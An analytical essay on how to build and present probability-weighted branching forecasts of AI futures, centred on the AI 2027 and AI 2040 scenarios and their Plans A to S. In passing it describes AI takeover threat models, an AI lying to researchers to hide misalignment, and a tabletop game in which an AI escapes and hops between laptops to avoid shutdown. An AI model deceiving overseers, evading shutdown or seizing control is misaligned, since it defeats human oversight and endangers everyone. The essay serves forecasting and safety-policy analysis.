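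They disagree much more about what a race would lead to. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, which rest on somewhat looser assumptions than Lifland's table, run from 10 percent for Kokotajlo to 55 percent for Greenblatt. Replacing Lifland's 25 percent with those figures would move the total from 39 percent to 33 or 51 percent. Christiano (2026), former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is close to Greenblatt's end of the range. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly a 50 percent risk of takeover. A reader could learn more about the overall danger by finding out why these people disagree about racing than by refining the weights.

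Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. This is reasonable, since large errors in the individual figures could leave the ranking unchanged. The 39 percent total is less reliable because it depends on every estimate in the table.

Authors who combine several forecasters' estimates should multiply each forecaster's probability for a branch by that forecaster's risk within it, then average the results. Suppose one forecaster thinks a race is 80 percent likely and, if it happens, has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, while another puts these figures at 20 and 90 percent. They give a catastrophic race probabilities of 8 and 18 percent, which average 13 percent. Averaging the branch probabilities and the risks separately and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, which is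 higher than either forecaster's estimate.

### Keeping something for the futures nobody wrote

The illustrative weights are too confident because they add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for anything else. The AI Futures Project describes its five plans only as the main ways the United States could respond, and the supplement counts Plan S, an indefinite halt, under "Other". The supplement also defines Plan D as a race in which companies spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety, and Plan E as an even worse case in which they spend less.

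Cutting every weight by a tenth leaves 10 percent for these other futures and reduces the written plans' contribution from 39.3 percentage points to 35.4. The total would be about 35 percent if every unwritten future ended in a takeover, and about 45 percent if none did. That ten-point gap is more than twice the gain from moving ten points of weight from Plan D to Plan A.

The remainder includes futures from both ends of the scale, since the authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, while Plan E is worse than Plan D. Its average danger may therefore differ from that of the written branches. An author can divide the remainder into two or three rough groups and estimate each one without writing more stories.

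The branches must also be mutually exclusive, which is harder when governments can change course. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might start with domestic regulation and then expand it into an international agreement. That future would begin as Plan C+ and end as something like Plan A. An author could classify each future by the plan in force on a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, or add a separate branch for futures that move from C+ to A.

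Readers can easily overlook such differences in definition when plans share a label. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had earlier used the same letters for plans that needed progressively less political will. In his Plan B, the American government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. *AI 2040* includes sabotaging China in its definition of Plan B, but Greenblatt's earlier definition does not. He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, rising to 75 percent under Plan E. In *AI 2040*, he and his co-authors gave estimates for Plan A ranging from 19 to 30 percent. These may be higher partly because views changed and partly because they include attempts at the plan that go badly.

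The same caution applies to the odds of Plan A itself. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent, but that range also covers similar plans, so it should be higher than the supplement's 3 to 15 percent. The forecasters may also have changed their minds. Lawfare's introduction to a podcast episode about the scenario says Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. Published probabilities should therefore include the date of the estimate and a description of what it covers.

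### Why a better plan may help less than the table suggests

The increase from 39 to 44 percent may not measure the benefit of persuading the United States to adopt Plan A more often, because worlds that adopt Plan A probably differ from worlds that race in other ways. For example, governments in the Plan A worlds may trust each other more, which would make any plan safer.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the problem. They reproduce Lifland's 72 percent for Plan A and 25 percent for Plan D, but in this example the result also depends on relations between the United States and China.

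| | Good relations | Bad relations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds that adopt Plan A | 80% | 20% |
| Share of worlds that race | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of avoiding takeover in a race | 45% | 20% |

Among worlds that adopt Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72. Among worlds that race, it is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.25, which is 47 points lower. But if somebody persuaded a typical racing world to adopt Plan A, relations would still probably be bad, so the chance would rise only 23 points, to 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48. Moving ten points of weight from racing to Plan A would then raise the total from 39.3 percent to 41.6, not to the 44 that the 47-point difference implies. Even if a campaign converted all the racing worlds with good relations before any of the others, the total would rise by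 3.2 points rather than 4.7.

Plan A is better than racing in both columns, so the example doesn't weaken the case for choosing it. But part of the apparent benefit comes from the kind of world in which governments choose it.

Statisticians distinguish between *conditioning* on an event, which means learning that it has happened, and *intervening*, which means making it happen. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probabilities for an outcome *O*, a plan *A* and a background condition *g* are

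P(*O* | *A*) = Σ P(*g* | *A*) × P(*O* | *A*, *g*)

P(*O* | do(*A*)) = Σ P(*g*) × P(*O* | *A*, *g*).

The sums run over all values of *g*. The first equation weights each background condition by how common it is among worlds where governments adopt the plan. The second weights it by how common it is among all the worlds in which somebody might intervene, which in the example are the racing worlds. The equations give the same answer when *g* doesn't affect whether governments adopt the plan.

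Calculating a total across a tree's branches requires the probability of an outcome given that a plan is adopted, while choosing between plans requires its probability given an intervention to get the plan adopted. Lifland's assumption that somebody attempts each plan from early 2029 could mean either. If he pictured the sort of world that would attempt Plan A, the 39 percent total makes sense, but the 44 percent overstates what advocacy could achieve. If he pictured the same world attempting each plan in turn, his figures are suitable for comparing plans but may give the wrong total. A supplement could avoid the ambiguity by stating which relations, technology and political leadership it holds fixed.

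The bias can also go the other way. If governments adopted Plan A only after a near-disaster, as with the licences in the earlier example, the plain conditional probability would understate the plan's benefit.

An attempt to make a plan more likely may also change what happens if the attempt fails. Plan D is the most dangerous plan in the first table, but it is so likely that it contributes the most to the chance of avoiding a takeover, 10 points out of 39.3. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander uses a similar argument against campaigners who want safety-minded companies and countries to stop unilaterally. Alexander supports a global pause but expects it probably won't happen. He worries that if safety-minded companies stop and their employees quit, people who care less about safety will do the work instead.

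Even a small side effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of a campaign for Plan A. In the table, the average chance of avoiding a takeover outside Plan A is 35.7 percent. Suppose a campaign raises Plan A's weight from 10 to 15 percent, taking the extra five points from the other plans in proportion. If it also lowers that average to 33.5 percent, a fall of just over two points, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover stays the same. Zvi rejects Alexander's conclusion and argues that people who resign from the leading companies while raising the alarm do help. They disagree partly about the size of this side effect, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

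### Conditional markets and paired questions

A *conditional prediction market* lets people bet on an outcome under a stated condition and cancels the bets if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose government policies, which he calls *futarchy*. One contract might pay $1 if the United States adopts Plan A and humans avoid an AI takeover by 2040, with a refund if the United States doesn't adopt Plan A. A second contract would work the same way for Plan D. Traders who agreed with the invented numbers would pay 72 cents for the first and 25 cents for the second.

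A government could easily mistake the 47-cent gap for the plan's effect, which is only 23 points in the example. Traders have no reason to correct the gap, because they make or lose money only if the plan is adopted. For them, 72 cents is the right price even if they know that Plan A succeeds partly because it tends to be adopted when conditions are already favourable. The blogger dynomight makes this objection at length in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025).

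Choosing at random would solve the problem. If a government used a lottery to choose between two inspection rules, the worlds under each rule would otherwise be alike on average, so the difference in price would measure the effect of the rule. This might work for small rules that affect many similar data centres, but no president would decide by lottery whether to sign a treaty with China.

Unlikely branches also attract little trading. Suppose the Plan A contract is 10 cents too cheap. If the plan has a 10 percent chance of adoption, the expected profit is one cent per contract, and the money may be tied up for years. Traders who bet on human extinction also can't collect if they win, which discourages them from betting on the worst outcomes and could make the price of survival too high.

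Paired conditional questions, which ask forecasters for the chance of an outcome with and without some event, have the same basic weakness even though no one bets money. The difference between the answers measures how informative the event is about the outcome, but not how much someone could change the outcome by causing the event. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know how informative events were because they were looking for warning signs of extinction.

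Question writers can bring conditional forecasts closer to measuring the causal effect of a choice by also asking about the background. In the invented example, forecasters would estimate the chance of avoiding a takeover under each plan, first assuming good relations and then bad, and the author would weight the estimates. Question writers can also make the event depend on something almost irrelevant to the danger. A question about what happens "if Congress requires licences" could specify that the bill passes by one vote after a senator changes sides over an unrelated dispute. Forecasters then have less reason to infer that an accident has frightened Congress or that AI is unusually dangerous. A detailed trunk serves much the same purpose by describing the world at the moment of the choice.

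### How a written story changes the estimates

People tend to find a story more convincing when it includes a cause. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Both events together can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 percent for the combination and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

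A reader may give "China discovers a hidden American data centre and the treaty collapses" a higher probability than "the treaty collapses", although the first can't happen without the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). It's a serious problem for scenario authors because their work is largely to supply causes. They can guard against it by asking first for the probability that the treaty collapses, then for the probability that China discovers the data centre, given that the treaty collapses.

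Dividing a future into parts also tends to raise its total probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this by proposing that people judge a description by the amount of evidence it brings to mind, which they called its *support*, *s*. The judged probability of one possibility against another is

P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People think of less evidence for a general description such as "a slowdown" than for the separate descriptions "a slowdown by treaty" and "a slowdown by companies" together. If *A* consists of the separate possibilities *A*₁ and *A*₂, and *s* is how strong the evidence for a description seems, then typically *s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂), although both sides describe the same events.

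One of their experiments asked 120 Stanford students about a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them an average probability of 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when the category was split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The correct figure for unnatural causes was about 8 percent, so listing the parts doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate.

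By the same reasoning, splitting *AI 2040*'s Plan C into C and C+ may have raised the total probability the authors gave to a slowdown without a treaty. The published ranges don't show whether it did. An author could check by asking some forecasters for the combined probability and others for a probability for each plan.

Conversely, people underestimate the probability of futures that nobody describes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named groups of causes, such as battery trouble, and a category for all other problems. The 93 people who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8 percent. Another 29 people saw a version with three of the six groups removed. They should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8 percent to cover the missing causes, but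 they gave it only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what the diagram left out.

A branching forecast resembles the shortened diagram. Readers see five plans and may give "something else" only a few percent, although it covers many more possible futures than the plans do. Authors can counter this by listing examples, such as a global halt, a race with almost no safety work, or automation that arrives before anyone has chosen a plan. But a long list could inflate the estimate for "something else", just as listing separate causes inflated the estimate for unnatural deaths. Collecting estimates with and without the list at least shows how much the wording matters.

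Writing scenarios can distort experts' judgements even when they try to keep an open mind. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which people judged the probabilities of several futures for Canada and Japan before and after working through scenarios that led to each one. The exercises raised their estimates for many of the futures at once, so the probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. "Foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas and readily revise their views, were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes had been the better forecasters in his main study, so choosing good forecasters does not prevent this effect.

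Probabilities that total more than 100 percent are easy to notice, but scaling them all down may not correct the error behind them. Suppose a forecaster gives three new futures 30 percent each and the continuation of current trends 50 percent. Dividing all four by 1.4 gives about 21, 21, 21 and 36 percent. If the scenario exercise inflated only the three new futures, their share of the total is still too high. The forecaster would do better to return to the estimates from before the exercise and look for a reason to change each one.

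Writing about Plan A at such length may have raised the probability that *AI 2040* assigns to it, even though Plan D still has the highest odds. Estimates made before the writing began, or by forecasters who had read only a short, neutral description of each plan, would help measure this effect. A team writing a new set of scenarios could easily collect both before the first draft.

### Whether to publish the weights

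The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to understand each possible future and the decisions that could lead to it, and to discuss policies that might shape or prevent it, rather than focus on which was most probable. This makes sense for scenarios meant for testing plans, since an official can ask whether a hospital would survive a wave of automated hacking without knowing exactly how likely the attack is. Weights that added up to 100 percent across the ten endings would also be misleading, because the centre left out some combinations for lack of relevance to policy, not because they were unlikely.

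But officials must also decide how much to spend, and that depends on how likely each ending is. Suppose a defence against automated hacking costs €100 million, would prevent €2 billion of losses in the ending where such hacking spreads, and is useless in the other nine. On average, it pays for itself if that ending has a probability above 5 percent. A ministry deciding whether to buy the defence is therefore implicitly judging whether the probability is above 5 percent, even if nobody has written down a number.

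When authors supply no weights, some readers treat all the stories as equally likely. Each scenario's probability then depends on how many endings it has. The centre's five scenarios have two endings each, so equal weights give each scenario 20 percent. If the centre added a third ending to "Take-off", that scenario's probability would rise to three elevenths, or 27 percent, without any new evidence about AI.

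Climate researchers had this argument over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which contained 40 scenarios in four families and gave none of them a probability. The panel's next assessment, in 2001, used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely the different parts of that range were. He argued that if experts didn't tell them, policymakers would have to guess, probably with less knowledge.

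Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observation. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, they argued, to see how often each population level or energy policy occurs. They feared that experts' subjective probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind numbers with little basis. That same year, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper still published a probability distribution for warming in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 4.9°C.

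Schneider was right that if a report leaves out probabilities, others will supply them, and they may not weight the scenarios equally. Researchers and journalists often presented the highest of the emissions pathways that replaced the 2000 set as "business as usual". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked them to stop treating a worst case as the most likely outcome. Grübler and Nakićenović's objection also has force, especially for AI, where even the specialists who wrote *AI 2040* put the chance of surviving a race anywhere from 10 to 55 percent. But this disagreement should be published, because readers who see both figures are less likely to mistake an estimate for a measurement than readers who see only an average.

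Publishing probabilities for decision branches can also influence the decision itself. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", but a politician who reads that its odds are 3 to 15 percent could decide it isn't worth the effort. High odds for Plan D could make racing seem inevitable. A president choosing between the plans needs only the likely results of each, but a foreign government needs the odds of each choice, because it has to prepare for whatever the president does. It would be reasonable to give the estimated results of each plan the most prominence and put the odds of adoption in a supplement for readers who can't influence the choice.

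The president needs probabilities for chance branches as much as anyone does, but a range is often enough. If forecasters put the hacking scenario between 8 and 25 percent, the ministry can buy its defence without waiting for them to agree, because the whole range is above the 5 percent threshold. If the range is 2 to 25 percent, the decision depends on whose estimate the ministry trusts, so it has a reason to ask the forecasters what they disagree about.

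## Writing the branches and presenting them to readers

Many readers of a branching forecast will read only the story and never open the supplements that contain its model and probabilities. The way authors write the story and lay it out therefore affects what readers think the forecast claims.

### Writing *AI 2027*

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

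Authors who write a scenario in chronological order have to explain each event by what they have already written. But they may discover only near the end that an earlier chapter needs to change, so a second draft is useful. In the published version, China steals an American model in early 2027, and the chapters on 2026 explain why by showing that China is short of chips and falling behind, and that the American company's security can't stop a determined government.

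Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome in the first ending, the race. They say in a footnote that the more hopeful slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The race ending therefore shows roughly what they expected to happen if the company kept going, while the slowdown ending shows one way things could turn out well.

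Two full-length endings aren't necessarily equally likely. The length of a story depends on how much the author has to explain, and an unlikely outcome may need more explanation than a likely one.

Readers could object that the slowdown ending needs too much luck. After the vote, the company switches to a design that lets researchers catch misalignment as it emerges, and they make breakthroughs in alignment. A small committee gains control of the resulting superintelligence and mostly uses it for good. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weak enough to accept a deal. If each of these four steps had a 60 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be only about 13 percent.

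Some of the group's later estimates support the complaint. The Plan C branch of *AI 2040* sends readers to this ending. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at about 70 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20. So at least two of the authors think a takeover is more likely than the published ending even if the leading company slows down. An author could prevent some confusion by stating above each ending whether it came from asking what would happen next or what success would require.

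### The fork in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* divides in its chapter on 2029, after an American election in which AI was the main issue. The new president has five options:

- In Plan A, the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their chips and pause new training runs, then resume research in the open. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and move on towards superintelligence in 2040.
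- In Plan B, the president merges the main American labs into one project and sabotages China's. By 2031 the choice is between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.
- In Plan C, talks with China fail and the leading company briefly pauses. As its rivals catch up, it resumes and spends part of its lead on safety.
- In Plan D, companies race with little regulation and go from an automated coder in early 2030 to superintelligence in early 2031.
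- In Plan S, China agrees to a global moratorium on frontier development. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms, and secret projects appear.

The plans differ in strategy, but much of the plot depends on whether the United States lets China verify American compliance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiations fail in Plans B, C and D because it refuses. The fork could therefore have two stages, starting with the president's decision on whether to admit Chinese inspectors. A president who admits them could then pursue a managed slowdown or a halt, and one who refuses could choose between sabotage, a short slowdown and a race. This version would show officials more clearly which concession matters.

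*AI 2040* also changes a timing parameter. Without intervention, AI would fully automate AI research in 2030, rather than in 2027 as in the earlier scenario. Hamamoto explains that each date began as one author's estimate, made when work on the scenario started, of the year by which this had roughly even odds of happening. The 2027 estimate was Kokotajlo's and the 2030 estimate was Larsen's.

The later date changes who makes the decisions as well as when. If AI automates research in 2027, the president elected in 2024 has to deal with it. If that happens in 2030, voters have had an election in which to react, and a new president has had a year to negotiate. The earlier timetable would leave hardly any time for some of *AI 2040*'s options.

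Comparing the two publications still doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the second one also assumes a much wiser American government. Plan D, a race that starts three years later, comes closest. But once it reaches superintelligence, it refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*, so the authors evidently think three extra years change little about how a race ends. Readers who think those years would bring better security or better safety research have no branch to read, and neither do readers who expect much slower progress. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan should adapt if progress is much slower.

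### Separating recommendations from predictions

In a footnote, *AI 2027* criticises writers who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. *AI 2040* has to mix them, because it recommends a policy and predicts its effects. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything in it is a prediction except the key recommendations, which are discussed in a supplement called "Plan A assumptions". He admitted that the authors could have made this clearer.

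His rule covers most cases. The president's offer to China is a recommendation, and China's acceptance is a prediction about how it would respond. But some details fit neither category well. In the scenario, the government pays every American adult $45,000 in 2032 from fees on computing power and robots, while people in other countries receive an average of $1,200. The authors don't consider this fair and call it a concession to political reality, so a reader who took the payments for a recommendation would misjudge what they want.

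Even the events before the fork aren't every author's best guess. Kokotajlo thinks the years up to 2029 could go as described but will probably go a bit faster. The year in the title, 2040, is also partly a storytelling choice. That is when governments in the scenario give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and the final run to superintelligence starts soon after. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the timing is just for narrative flow. If the AIs said it would take until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, he thinks people should wait until then.

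Authors could use three symbols in the margin to distinguish actions they recommend, responses they predict, and assumptions they made for the story or to keep it politically realistic. Only important events, such as the treaty, the first inspection and the payments, would need a symbol.

### Where to split and what to change

Branches should share the same text until the event that separates them. If an author writes the early years separately for each branch, the versions end up with small differences, such as a Chinese company that is three months behind in one and six in the other, and readers can't tell whether the differences matter. *AI 2040* has this problem in Plans C and D, where it refers readers to *AI 2027*, whose events take place three years earlier under a different president.

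Branches should also change one cause at a time. The endings of *AI 2027* change two, because the company either slows down or races, and its attempts at alignment either work or fail:

| | Alignment works | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | Slowdown ending | No story |
| Company races | No story | Race ending |

Someone who reads only these endings might conclude that slowing down turns certain disaster into certain success. Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under the similar Plans C and D are much closer, at 40 and 25 percent. Adding a paragraph on a company that slows down but still loses control, and another on one that races but keeps control, would give readers a better idea of what the vote achieves.

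The text should name the people who decide and describe what they know and what they could lose. "America slows down" could mean a law, a presidential order or a decision by one chief executive, and each would call for different lobbying. In the AI Futures Project's summary of *AI 2027*, company leaders and senior defence officials vote on whether to slow down. Researchers have caught the AI lying about work that could expose its misalignment, but the evidence is still speculative, and China is only a few months behind. Those voting would also lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

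Another useful test is to ask, "Is the world in equilibrium?" By this, the AI Futures Project means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what others are doing and the limits it faces. In the licensing example, companies that need a licence for large training runs have an incentive to move those runs abroad. If none does so in the story, the author has to explain why, perhaps because the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries or because no other country has enough electricity.

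One reader objected that real leaders don't behave this way, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and his inconsistent policy on chip exports. The project accepts that people may act against their own interests out of ignorance or because they can't coordinate, but it asks the author to explain why. This seems right. The test works well for finding moves an author has overlooked, but it can't show that a particular president will make them.

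A comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* shows how the test can suggest a new branch. If voters dislike AI companies as much as the scenario assumes, a presidential candidate could gain support by promising to nationalise them. Plan B comes close, but its president takes control of the labs to beat China. In Plan A, private companies keep training the models, and the commenter doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would allow this.

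### Scenario scrutiny

Writing a branch can also test the policy it describes by exposing problems in it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that every plan for advanced AI should have to pass this test.

Some proposals prove incomplete as soon as an author tries to write them into a scenario. For "democratic, multinational development of AGI", the author has to specify which countries take part and what they vote on. Retraining displaced workers has helped during earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work and is about to master robotics, the author has to find jobs for them to retrain for. For a plan to "beat China" to AGI, the author has to describe what happens afterwards. The blogger Gwern points out that China might respond with a crash programme and catch up within a year, and asks what the United States would do with that year.

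The group found a serious gap in its draft of *AI 2040*. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but a robust agreement requires ways to check what the other side's data centres are doing, and much of that technology did not exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The exercise also changed which policies the group considered most urgent.

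According to Alexander, the verification technology would take one or two years to get ready. If AI would otherwise automate research in 2030, a president who started only after taking office in January 2029 might be too late. The published scenario deals with this partly by using crude checks in the first year, based on declared chip sales, inspections and a halt to all new training. The crash programme makes the story more consistent, but it also adds an event that has to happen before Plan A can work. An author who adds such an event should lower the probability of the whole path unless the earlier estimate already allowed for it.

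The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of the method, including that readers may argue about details that don't matter, because a story states guesses and firm predictions in the same tone. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38 percent probability". Footnotes can mark which details are guesses. *AI 2027* has the Defense Department sign a particular type of contract with the company, and says in a footnote that its authors aren't at all confident about the type and chose one to be concrete.

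A scenario also takes much longer to read than a list of principles. The launch post for *AI 2040* said that summaries didn't do the plan justice, but two months later the group added a one-page summary for policymakers. The choice of material also matters for policymakers. In an *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that politicians would be persuaded by something so far outside their usual concerns. The group had already moved its account of how to divide up the galaxies to an epilogue, but Kokotajlo said the ending still alarmed many people, and he was unsure whether they should have left it out.

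Writing a scenario in detail can also make its writers more confident, even if they have skipped over a part they don't understand. They may also become attached to one scenario and design policies that work only there. The group considers this perhaps the biggest risk, and it is one reason they want to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

The result of the test depends on the scenario. The project argues that making AI companies liable for damage would do little in *AI 2027*. By the crucial moment, the leading company has a system it may not be able to control and a Chinese rival two months behind, and the risk of a lawsuit wouldn't change its decision. But the project accepts that liability could work well if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. Authors should therefore test a policy in several branches and note how much they had to change each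 story before the policy made a difference.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The project compares the test to asking construction firms for a blueprint, which helps a client reject bad bids but doesn't oblige the client to accept a good one.

### Tabletop games as a source of branches

An author working alone has to imagine what every government and company would do. In a tabletop game, different people play these roles, and each looks for moves that help their own side. This makes the resulting story more likely to pass the equilibrium test.

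Kokotajlo says his group has run about 100 games. Most start a few months before AI automates AI research and last six or seven turns, covering about a year. Usually the United States and China race, the companies race one another, and the president struggles with the companies for control. By the end, the players have typically given superintelligent AIs so much responsibility that the AIs could easily take over if they were misaligned.

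One unexpected situation came up three or four times in the games. An AI escapes and moves between collections of laptops to avoid being shut down. Frightened governments close most data centres and start a slow, transparent international project, while the United States, China or both secretly continue with a small number of smuggled chips. The games ran out of time before anyone found out who would win. This situation would make a good branch because the agreement comes from an accident instead of a president's foresight, and authors could work out several endings for it.

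In about ten other games, the United States and China had already agreed informally to try something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but some of the failures would also make useful branches. One type of failure happened roughly twice. Governments limited computing power without making research transparent, and they made little progress on alignment for several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

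The better results don't show that Plan A is achievable, because the organisers assumed the hardest step, getting both governments interested. The games also can't show how hard alignment is, because in the standard version the person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned. A takeover may therefore depend on one player's opinion. The group used some of the games to write *AI 2027* and started many others from that scenario, so the games' resemblance to it is weak evidence that the scenario is right.

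Intelligence Rising, a separate series of games, has similar strengths and limits. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Races were destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Forecasters can use these patterns to choose events for a branch, such as a theft that undermines a treaty. However, the patterns come from the organisers' observations, and the organisers also designed the rules players were responding to.

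Such counts estimate how often an event happens in the game, and they shouldn't be treated as real-world probabilities. If an event never happened in 43 games, the standard calculation puts its chance in a single game below about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But that limit applies only to games with similar players and the same rules. The chance of the event in the real world could be much higher if, for example, the rules give players no way to cause it.

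### Forks, controls and questionnaires

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* present their branches as a *fork in the text*. The reader reaches a decision in the story and clicks on one of the options. This format explains causes well because the reader already knows the people involved and can follow what the choice leads to. But it makes the options look equally likely, and some readers will open only one.

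*Parameter controls* let readers change a model's assumptions. On the AI Futures Project's website for its AI Futures Model, readers can edit the parameters and see how the forecast dates change. A reader who doubts that AI's time horizon will keep doubling every four months can try seven months instead. Readers can see which assumptions matter, but not who would do what in the resulting world, and they can combine values that make little sense together.

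Most visitors will probably leave nearly all of the 33 parameters at their starting values, so those values matter. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a summary of a post by the group, reports that, to reduce public confusion, the site switched its starting values from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which give earlier dates. A site could avoid favouring either by opening with both results side by side. It could also offer a preset for each written branch, so a reader who finishes a story can load its assumptions and change one.

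In a *questionnaire*, readers answer questions about what they expect and then read the future that matches their answers. The questions might cover whether AI will automate research by 2030, whether governments will cooperate and whether alignment will work. This format can cover far more outcomes than a fork because each reader reads only one outcome. With 28 outcomes and two answers per question, some readers will need to answer at least five questions, since four can separate only 16 outcomes. Readers also learn which beliefs lead to which futures, and two people who reach different outcomes can find the first question they answered differently.

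The outcome that a yes-or-no questionnaire leads to can look more certain than it is. If a reader is 70 percent confident in each of five answers, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The outcome may not even be the most likely one by the reader's own estimates. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that governments will cooperate and, if they do, a 55 percent chance that the agreement will last. The questionnaire leads to a lasting agreement, which has a 33 percent chance. If the reader is also 90 percent sure of a race if governments don't cooperate, the chance of a race by that route is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent, but the reader never sees this more likely outcome. A questionnaire that asked for probabilities instead could multiply them and list the most likely outcomes in order.

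These formats work well together. Authors could write a few branches in full, let readers adjust the dates, and use a short questionnaire to direct readers to the branch closest to their own views. A general audience should see the forked story first, because readers need opinions about things the story explains before they can use the date controls or the questionnaire.

### How readers go wrong

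The best-known misreading of *AI 2027* is to take its date as the authors' median forecast for AGI. The first footnote explains that it was their single most likely year. Elsewhere, *AI 2027* describes AI progress during 2027 as roughly their median guess. A reader could easily confuse the two statements, but they are compatible because the first is about when AGI arrives and the second is about how fast AI improves that year.

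The group published new forecasts in December 2025, and newspapers reported that it had delayed its predictions. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere contained substantial errors. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. According to Longterm Wiki, major outlets also exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the medians in the new ones.

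The invented forecaster from the beginning of this account had a most likely year of 2028 and a median of 2029. If the median later moves to 2030, the forecast has moved by one year, but someone who compares 2030 with the story's date of 2028 will report a two-year delay. The error can be much larger for a group. Kokotajlo's co-authors already had medians in the 2030s when *AI 2027* came out. If one of them had moved from 2032 to 2033, comparing 2033 with the year in the title would have made a one-year change look like six.

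A footnote is the wrong place for this information, because people who quote a scenario often know little more than its title. The opening page could have a label such as:

*Year shown in this story: 2028, our single most likely year for AI that automates programming. Chance that it happens by the end of 2028: 40 percent. Median: 2029. Estimated in April 2025.*

The 40 percent figure is probably the most useful part, since readers don't need statistics to see that the authors think a later date is more likely. A small bar chart of the probability for each year, with the story's year in a different colour, would show the same thing. If the authors disagree, each should have a separate row. The label also has to name the milestone, because an automated coder, AGI and superintelligence may arrive years apart.

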